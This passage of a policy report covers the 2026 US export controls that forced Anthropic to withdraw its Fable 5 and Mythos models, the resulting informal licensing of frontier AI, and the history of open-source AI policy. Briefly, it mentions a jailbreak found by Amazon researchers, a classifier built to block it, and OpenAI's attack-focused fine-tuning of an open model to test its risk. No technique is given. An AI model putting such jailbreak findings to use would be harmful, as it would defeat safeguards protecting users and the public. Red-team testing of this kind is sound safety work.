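The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets it privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security notes that the department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chip-making equipment to China. Lutnick combined the letter with the idea of a "deemed export", under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. Millions of people use Anthropic's models, and the company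 had no reliable way to check their nationality as they logged in. It could obey only by switching both models off for everyone, including Americans, so the export rule in effect controlled the models' release.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines whether Lutnick's order was lawful. The regulation he cited concerns military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but his order covered foreigners of every nationality. A deemed export also requires a "release" of the technology. Fable's users receive answers without seeing the model's weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply would be that rivals can train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation. But the regulations do not treat ordinary compiled software as a deemed export, even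 though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

A user of Anthropic's models sued on June 23. The controls ended a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Anthropic obeyed the controls, as most companies would if they risked criminal prosecution.

Lutnick relaxed the controls by letter, as he had imposed them. On June 26 he exempted "certain trusted partners" from the restrictions on Mythos 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Tech Policy Press quotes the letter, which named the approved organisations in an annex. The president's order had used the phrase "trusted partners" for a voluntary scheme, and the department now applied it to a compulsory one.

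On June 30 the department lifted the remaining controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, according to a letter seen by Reuters and reported by DW. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. In it, the company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, using the word differently from safety researchers.

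### A general policy, still unpublished

OpenAI was next, releasing its GPT-5.6 models on June 26 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes Altman, who called this "bad news" and said he had planned an open launch. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, reported that OpenAI did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a general release.

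The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to the administration to ask for details, according to the Center for American Progress.

Groups that disagree about most regulation described the outcome as a form of licensing. The Center for American Progress, which is close to the Democrats, called it licensing in all but name, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it "a licensing system in disguise". The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. Some people in the industry now missed President Biden's rules, according to a Politico report summarised in PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

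Clause 3(c) and the letter of June 12 do not strictly conflict, because the clause limits only what that section of the order authorises and Lutnick relied on export law. The Center for American Progress nevertheless sees a stark contradiction between them, and a company that had read the clause as a promise would have been proved wrong within two weeks.

### Anthropic, the Pentagon and the nuclear comparison

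Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the government over its refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had previously reserved for businesses linked to foreign adversaries. He also wrote on X that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have applied to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services. Within a day, OpenAI had signed its own contract for classified systems. The dispute was before two federal courts when Anthropic announced Mythos in April, according to the Al Habtoor Research Centre.

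*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, argues that Anthropic had helped make the case that officials used against it. AI companies had spent years comparing their technology to nuclear weapons and asking governments to limit its spread, while presenting themselves as its responsible guardians. But if AI is that dangerous, the paper argues, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a private company. On this account, the officials accepted the companies' view of the danger but rejected the idea that the companies should be the guardians.

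The argument is logically sound, and anyone who compares a product to a nuclear weapon should expect the state to take an interest. It explains the Pentagon dispute less well. Hegseth's department wanted to use Anthropic's models more freely, not to limit their spread, and it could have made the same demand of a company selling maps or trucks. The institution also says that the nuclear comparison was partly an attempt at regulatory capture, but its only evidence of intent is that the companies stood to gain.

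The argument fits the export controls much better, because Lutnick did try to keep a technology from foreigners. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models through distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay observes that this is also the best available argument for treating a conversation with Fable as an export, but nothing in Lutnick's letter suggests that he relied on it.

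### Victory, inversion or a response to capability

The practice of 2026 differed from the proposals of 2023 in nearly everything except the power to stop a release.

| | Proposals of 2023 | US practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A licensing law | Export law, a private letter and a voluntary framework |
| Who decides | An expert regulator | The commerce secretary, with the NSA judging which models are covered |
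| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation, loss of control | Cyberattacks |
| Standards | Rules that many groups help to write | A classified test and an unpublished framework |
| Outside checks | Independent experts and auditors | Government testers, who did not publish their results |
| Smaller developers | Exemptions or subsidies | No stated protection |

Safety advocates can still claim a victory. Two leading companies delayed or withdrew models at the government's insistence, and one strengthened its safeguards as a result. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* notes that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had long wanted the government to have this power. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* adds that a proper licensing law would need an official test for dangerous abilities anyway.

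The gain in safety looks small, though. Anthropic tested the jailbreak on other models and found that many weaker ones could spot the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but the government published nothing to contradict it. The order did not require officials to test for loss of human control, the danger that mattered most to many advocates.

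Transformer calls the result the worst kind of licensing system, because the government acted after the release and without agreed thresholds. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, confirmed to Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and said that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that leading companies may like such a system because they help design the framework and choose the "trusted partners", a term nobody has defined. The partners might then keep a powerful model to themselves indefinitely. Kapoor and Narayanan had feared a similar outcome from an ordinary licence, and Anderljung and colleagues had proposed their safeguards to prevent it.

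This criticism of the process is correct, but it does not quite amount to inversion, which would mean that officials had used a safety power to punish a company for its safety policy. The Pentagon dispute makes that suspicion reasonable, but the administration used its power to hold back a model it considered dangerous, which is what the proposals were for. The delay of GPT-5.6 also counts against the suspicion, since OpenAI was on good terms with the administration. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concluded from that delay that the government had not singled Anthropic out. The two cases differed in that OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order, but an official quoted by Axios said the administration had first asked Anthropic to hold the models back and had failed to persuade it.

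The administration rejected the name "licensing" but adopted the idea's strongest demand, so this was not the usual kind of dilution. It left out the conditions that would have limited the government itself, such as a statute, published standards and independent review. Officials could have understood the proposals and still dropped these conditions, because discretion was useful to them. Anthropic asked for the missing conditions on the day it shut the models down, writing that the power to block a release should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

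The capability of Mythos explains why an administration that opposed regulation changed course when it did, which neither account does. The proposals had been available for three years, and Congress had done nothing with them. Within two months of Anthropic's announcement, the president had signed an order that dealt with the one danger Mythos had made obvious. The official who talked to Axios in June said that Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems. Bessent was worried about banks, a concern that does not depend on Bostrom's ideas about AI.

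If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak revealed nothing special, the models' capabilities explain the order better than they explain the letter of June 12. The letter looks more like the work of officials who were already alarmed and had just received a warning from Amazon. The models' capabilities also do not explain the form of the response. Other governments faced the same models but had no power to switch them off, so their responses are not a fair comparison.

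The safety community's influence is easier to see in how the government acted than in why it acted. The government's testing centre had worked with Anthropic for nearly two years before the crisis, under agreements that grew out of the safety institute. Officials also first learned how dangerous Mythos was from Anthropic, a company founded by safety researchers. Anthropic chose to restrict the model's release and announce its abilities, though another developer might have said less.

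## Open-source AI: from a community's practice to corporate and national strategy

Open-source developers, who had reason to fear licensing, had already campaigned against the EU's AI Act. Schranz (2023) applied the sociology of expectations to that campaign in *Open-Source AI and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, a master's thesis at an Austrian university.

### The exemption in Europe's AI Act

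Schranz first read 29 policy papers, from the European Commission's proposal of April 2021 to the text the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, and marked the passages that mentioned or might affect open source. She then searched the web for forecasts of how the act would affect open-source developers and analysed ten of them closely. Seven argued against regulating open source, or for regulating it less. They came from the Brookings Institution, the software trade association BSA, GitHub (which wrote two), Mozilla, LAION and the advocacy group Open Future. The three that argued for including it came from the engineers' association IEEE, the research institute ALLAI and the AI Now Institute.

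The Commission's proposal did not mention open source, but it covered systems supplied "free of charge", so volunteers could not be sure that it excluded them. The first explicit mention came in September 2022, when the Parliament's legal affairs committee proposed to exempt open-source systems until somebody charged for them or for services such as technical support. In December the Council, which represents the member states, decided to cover all general-purpose systems, open or not. The Parliament's text of June 2023 exempted open-source components in general but not foundation models, the large models that other developers adapt for many purposes.

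Both sides worried about the burden on small developers. Opponents of regulation predicted that volunteers could not afford to comply and would stop publishing, leaving Europe dependent on a few foreign companies. Supporters predicted that exempting open-source models would put the whole burden on small firms that build products from them, and that flaws in the models would spread to every product.

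Opponents of regulation also tended to describe the open-source community and Big Tech as two separate camps, so that a burden on one would help the other. Schranz found this misleading, because large American companies contribute heavily to open-source projects and profit from other contributors' work. Her sample supports this, since three of the seven texts against regulation came from organisations with ties to Microsoft, which owns GitHub and founded BSA.

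The thesis is better evidence of how people argued than of what influenced legislators. It covers only ten texts, most of which Schranz found in the first two pages of a search engine's results, and she says that a match between a forecast and an amendment does not prove influence. She concludes that the case for regulation was "more robust". Van Lente ties that term to how many people have helped to form and examine a vision. By that measure, the other side, which had seven texts, should have been more robust. Schranz seems to have meant that the arguments for regulation stood up better to criticism, which is a judgement about their merits.

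Schranz finished her thesis before the final negotiations, which produced two exemptions. The first, in Article 2(12) (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*), exempts AI systems, meaning finished applications, released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, fall under the act's bans or have to meet its transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. The second covers general-purpose models and removes only some of the developer's duties. The European Commission's *Article 53* lists the duties on documentation, copyright and training data, Article 54 adds the duty to appoint a representative, and Article 55 adds duties on systemic risk.

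| Duty of the developer | Closed model | Open model | Open model with "systemic risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for obeying copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
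| Assess and reduce systemic risks | No, unless it has such risks | No | Yes |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if developers used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it. Legislators thus accepted the open-source argument for smaller models and the safety argument for the most powerful ones.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) clarified who is responsible for a model under the AI Act. They are not binding, but the Commission will follow them when it enforces the act. The developer who uploads a model to a public repository is responsible for it, not the company that hosts the repository. In a collaborative project, responsibility usually falls on the coordinator. People who modify someone else's model become responsible for the result only if they use more than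 about a third of the computing power that went into the original, which few hobbyists could afford. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, a developer who makes money from the model loses the open-source exemption.

inno3's *Open Source and AI* criticises the exemption as largely formal and its definition of openness as minimal. A developer has to publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but not the training data or enough detail for anyone to reproduce the model. The committee's draft of 2022 had defined open-source AI as including "test and training data". That condition disappeared on the way to the final law, as the certainty trough predicts. The data was also the part that companies were least willing to publish, so self-interest explains the loss at least as well.

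### Who decides what "open" means

The Open Source Initiative was working on its own definition of open-source AI while the EU was legislating. According to Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), its public consultation began in 2022 and the first version came out in October 2024, nearly three months after the AI Act came into force. The Initiative asked for more than the EU did, but it did not require developers to release their training data, partly because they often have no legal right to publish medical records or copyrighted books.

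Other researchers doubted that one yes-or-no test could work for AI. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) describes Irene Solaiman's six-step scale from fully open to fully closed, and the Model Openness Framework, which sorts models into three classes. These schemes describe real models more accurately than a single definition does, but they also make it harder to say that a company has misused the word "open".

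Meta's Llama models caused the longest argument about the term "open source". Meta gave the first version to selected researchers in February 2023, and someone soon leaked the weights. That July it published Llama 2 for anyone to download, called it open source and allowed most commercial uses. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users, meaning Meta's largest rivals, needed a separate licence that Meta could refuse. Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, complained that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". When the Initiative published its definition of open-source AI in 2024, Meta replied that no single definition existed.

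The Commission later took the same position as the Initiative on this point, and its guidelines rule out licences that restrict users by their number of customers. But neither governments nor companies have followed the Initiative on data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Initiative requires. Mozilla campaigns for open source, so it had no reason to make the field look worse. The prediction that originators lose the authority to define their terms therefore holds for most of the industry. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) calls this authority "definitional power" and warns that a few corporations hold much of the power to set the agenda.

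### Why companies publish their work

Companies often say they are "democratising" AI when they publish software or models. Osborne (2024), in *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes four things this can mean: letting more people use AI, letting more people develop it, sharing the profits, and sharing the power to make decisions about it. A company can do much of the first two without doing either of the others.

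Osborne studied 43 cases between 2018 and 2022 in which companies gave AI software to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source projects. Most had already published the software and were now giving up control over it. He collected the companies' proposals and announcements, received questionnaire responses from the maintainers of 16 projects, and interviewed ten maintainers and two foundation employees.

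All 16 maintainers who answered said attracting outside contributors was an important reason for the donation. Wider adoption mattered to 88 per cent, neutral governance to 81 per cent and influence over industry standards to 63 per cent. One maintainer expected "a community helping us achieve our own goals". In 38 per cent of cases the developers themselves had pushed for the donation, and several spoke of giving something back to the projects their work depended on.

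The largest donation was PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models that Meta handed over in 2022. People from another project guessed that Meta wanted to destroy TensorFlow, Google's competing toolkit, but nobody from PyTorch answered the questionnaire. Osborne also cites a study by Yue and Nagle, which found that after the donation Meta's contributions fell, those of chip makers rose, and the total did not increase. Giving up control therefore brought in some new companies but not the free labour that donors hoped for.

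Osborne discloses that he worked for the Linux Foundation as a contractor, and the maintainers who agreed to take part may have been more idealistic than those who did not. His study covered software, not models. As of 2024, no company had handed a model to a neutral foundation, so the companies that published weights had not shared control over their models' future development.

Meta has been frank about its reasons for publishing Llama. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, wrote that "openness isn't altruism", and Zuckerberg said that wider use would make the models better. A Google employee reached the same conclusion in a memo that leaked in May 2023. He wrote that volunteers who improved the first Llama after it leaked had given Meta "an entire planet's worth of free labor", and he advised Google to copy the strategy.

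In *Why ‘open’ AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024), Widder, Whittaker and West argue that companies often use the language of openness in ways that increase the concentration of power, as large firms had earlier done with open-source software. They examined what openness provides for each thing that goes into an AI system, including models, data, labour, software frameworks and computing power. At its best, openness lets outsiders inspect a system (transparency), use it for their own purposes (reusability) and build on it (extensibility). It does not give them the data centres, staff or customers of a large company.

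They also point out that powerful companies make opposing claims to influence policy. Some say that open AI serves innovation and democracy, and others say that it threatens safety. A company tends to make whichever claim suits its products, but this does not make either claim false.

Sarah Myers West works at the AI Now Institute, one of the three organisations in Schranz's sample that wanted regulation, so the article is partly a contribution to the dispute Schranz described. Its main point is still hard to deny. BigScience, an international group of researchers, relied on a French public supercomputer to build the open model BLOOM. Schranz estimated in 2023 that renting enough hardware just to run the model would cost more than $7,000 a month. *When Openness Fails* (2025) makes the same point about licences, arguing that permission to modify a model is worth little to someone who cannot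 pay for the computing.

In this report's terms, Meta diluted the idea of open source when it kept the name but did not release the training data or offer everyone the same terms. It is less clear whether Meta also inverted the idea. EleutherAI and LAION wanted to prevent a few companies from controlling the technology, and a licence that mostly inconveniences Google and Apple seems consistent with that aim. However, the licence also protects Meta, and Altman's 2022 email about discouraging new efforts shows that executives could see how a free model might keep smaller competitors from finding investors.

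### OpenAI, where openness met safety

OpenAI's founders promised openness partly for the sake of safety. In their December 2015 announcement, they said that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" and that they would encourage researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. Musk said in an interview at the time that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible.

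Six days after OpenAI was announced, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was popular among rationalists, published an essay called "Should AI Be Open?" He argued that if a dangerous AI is easier to build than a safe one, publishing everything helps whoever is least careful. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, discussed the essay in an email to Musk, Altman and Brockman on January 2, 2016. He agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit. It was "totally OK to not share the science", in his view, though sharing was the right strategy for the moment because it helped with recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

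OpenAI published this exchange in 2024 to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so it had a motive to select emails that helped its case. But a dated email responding to a particular essay is unusually direct evidence that an argument from the safety community reached the people who made the decision. The exchange also shows that, within a month of promising openness, the founders were privately planning to limit it.

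OpenAI later gave several reasons for withholding its models.

| Model | What OpenAI withheld | Reasons it gave |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | The weights of the full model, for nine months | Malicious use, such as fake news and spam |
| GPT-3 (June 2020) | The weights | Income from selling access; the difficulty of running so large a model; the ability to stop misuse |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | The weights, size, architecture and training method | Competition and safety |

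Safety appears as a reason in every row, but commercial reasons joined it as the models became valuable. The two are hard to separate, because a company that sells access through its own servers can both stop misuse and collect payment. The secrecy about GPT-4's size and architecture points more clearly to commercial reasons, since hiding these details does little to stop a criminal from misusing the model but does slow rivals. Some safety researchers would welcome that slowdown too, because they think publishing such details speeds up the AI race.

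By February 2023, OpenAI was acknowledging that it had become less open. Chatham House quotes its statement that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness" and its new aim to "safely share access". The French company Mistral began in 2023 as an open-source laboratory but withheld its best model less than a year later, according to Chatham House, which adds that critics have questioned how far safety explains such changes. Mistral later resumed publishing its largest models.

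OpenAI's tax filings, in which American non-profits must state their mission, show the same shift. In 2016 the mission included a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities along the way", but that sentence was gone by the 2018 filing. The mission in later filings referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". By the 2024 filing, it was only to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Critics noticed the loss of "safely", though the company's 2018 Charter had used nearly the same short wording and also promised work on safety. The loss of the words about financial return matters more. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a reorganisation that gave investors ordinary shares in its business, which a non-profit foundation still controls.

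OpenAI kept "open" in its name but gave up what the open-source community means by the word. This was what Alexander's essay had asked for, though OpenAI did not act only for his reasons. OpenAI defended withholding GPT-3 partly on grounds of safety, but the decision also helped prompt volunteers to found EleutherAI, the community that published the alternatives.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at a much lower price, and OpenAI then returned to open weights. Altman wrote within days of R1's release that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August OpenAI released two models under a permissive licence. Its staff had first tried to retrain the larger one for biological and cyber attacks and judged the result below the company's threshold for high risk. The company also promoted the models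 as American, saying they would help spread AI built on democratic values.

### Open weights as national policy

In 2024 a US Commerce Department agency studied open weights for President Biden and found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It advised the government to watch for new dangers instead. The agency assessed marginal risk, the standard that defenders of open release had proposed, so on this question officials adopted the community's idea almost unchanged.

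President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 moved US policy from tolerating open models to promoting them. The plan gave the familiar reasons that start-ups can use an open model without depending on one supplier, companies can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and academics can study it. It added that open models have "geostrategic value", because they could become the standard around the world, and that America needed leading ones "founded on American values". The plan also proposed easier access to computing power for researchers and start-ups. LAION had requested this in its 2023 petition, but through an international centre under public control, whereas the plan relied mainly on improving the market for computing power and expanding a national programme. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

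Chinese policy has addressed open source for longer. The 2021 five-year plan promised support for open-source communities. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, told officials to build up open-source AI and encouraged universities to give students credit for their contributions. DeepSeek had succeeded after the 2021 plan but before the 2025 policy, so the government was partly promoting something that companies had already made work. Open weights also suit companies that have too few advanced chips to serve customers around the world, because people who download a model supply the computing power.

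The Communist Party's newspaper presents the results as a national achievement. People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) celebrated the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, by the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as the largest open-source model in the world. The article explained that for AI models "open source" mainly means open weights. Most people now use the term this way, but this usage drops the distinction between the two that the Open Source Initiative had spent two years trying to establish.

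American commentators described the Chinese models as a strategic threat. In *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, Williams (2026) warned that America's frontier-model strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. In *The West’s open-source AI race kicks into high gear*, Capelouto (2026) reported in October that several Western companies had released open models within a week. Mozilla says that Washington "debated a ban and declined it" over the summer.

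The volunteers of 2020 mostly wanted to end a few companies' control of the technology, wherever those companies were. Governments instead wanted to keep other countries from setting the standard. Both aims can lead to the same release, but they conflict when a government decides that an open model helps its enemies. An open model is also an unusual national asset, since people in a rival country can download it on the first day. Its country of origin keeps the ability to make the next version and to choose what the model says by default. DeepSeek's models, for example, repeat Chinese official claims.

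Switzerland came closest to what LAION had asked for. A public consortium there trained a national model, Apertus, on public supercomputers and, according to Mozilla, published the weights, the data and the training code. Apertus is much less capable than the best commercial models, but it shows that a state can adopt the community's idea and keep its main demands if it pays for the work itself and does not need the most capable model.

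### Did the releases widen access?

Many people who use open models don't mind that the word "open" is misused. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) examines r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for people who run models on their own machines. The forum's users know that most of these models are only partly open. They judge a release by what the weights let them do, and they often accept the limits in exchange for a model that no volunteer group could afford to train. On this view, critics who measure every release against a formal definition miss much of its practical value.

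Open-source AI has considerable practical value. Mozilla gives the example of a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that uses open tools to build speech models under terms that keep the recordings with the communities that made them. It also describes a model that runs on a phone without a signal and lets farmers in East Africa diagnose a diseased cassava plant from a photograph. Mozilla estimates that the best open models trail the closed ones by about four months. By its account, the best open model in September 2026 was three points behind the leader on one index and cost 60 per cent as much.

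Open models also protect users from losing access because of someone else's decision. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers lost the model overnight. Nobody could have withdrawn a model running on a customer's own computer, a permanence that also worries safety researchers. For a hospital or a foreign government, keeping access may matter more than a few points on a performance index.

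*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites a finding that closed models account for 80 per cent of use and 95 per cent of revenue, even though open models cost about a sixth as much to run. These shares show that free weights had not yet taken much business from the leading companies, but not that people lack access, since many customers may prefer a better or more convenient product. Activity among open developers is also uneven, according to Osborne's doctoral thesis, *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which includes a study of the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

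The critics and the users are mostly answering different questions. Corporate releases have fulfilled one of EleutherAI and LAION's hopes by letting outsiders study modern models, and much interpretability research depends on these releases. But they have done little to help others reproduce the work, because companies keep the data and methods secret, and many more people have the weights than can produce them.

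That leaves users dependent on companies whose reasons for publishing may not last. In July 2025, a year after writing an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", Zuckerberg said that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". People who had downloaded Llama could keep it, but had no say in whether Meta would publish its successors.
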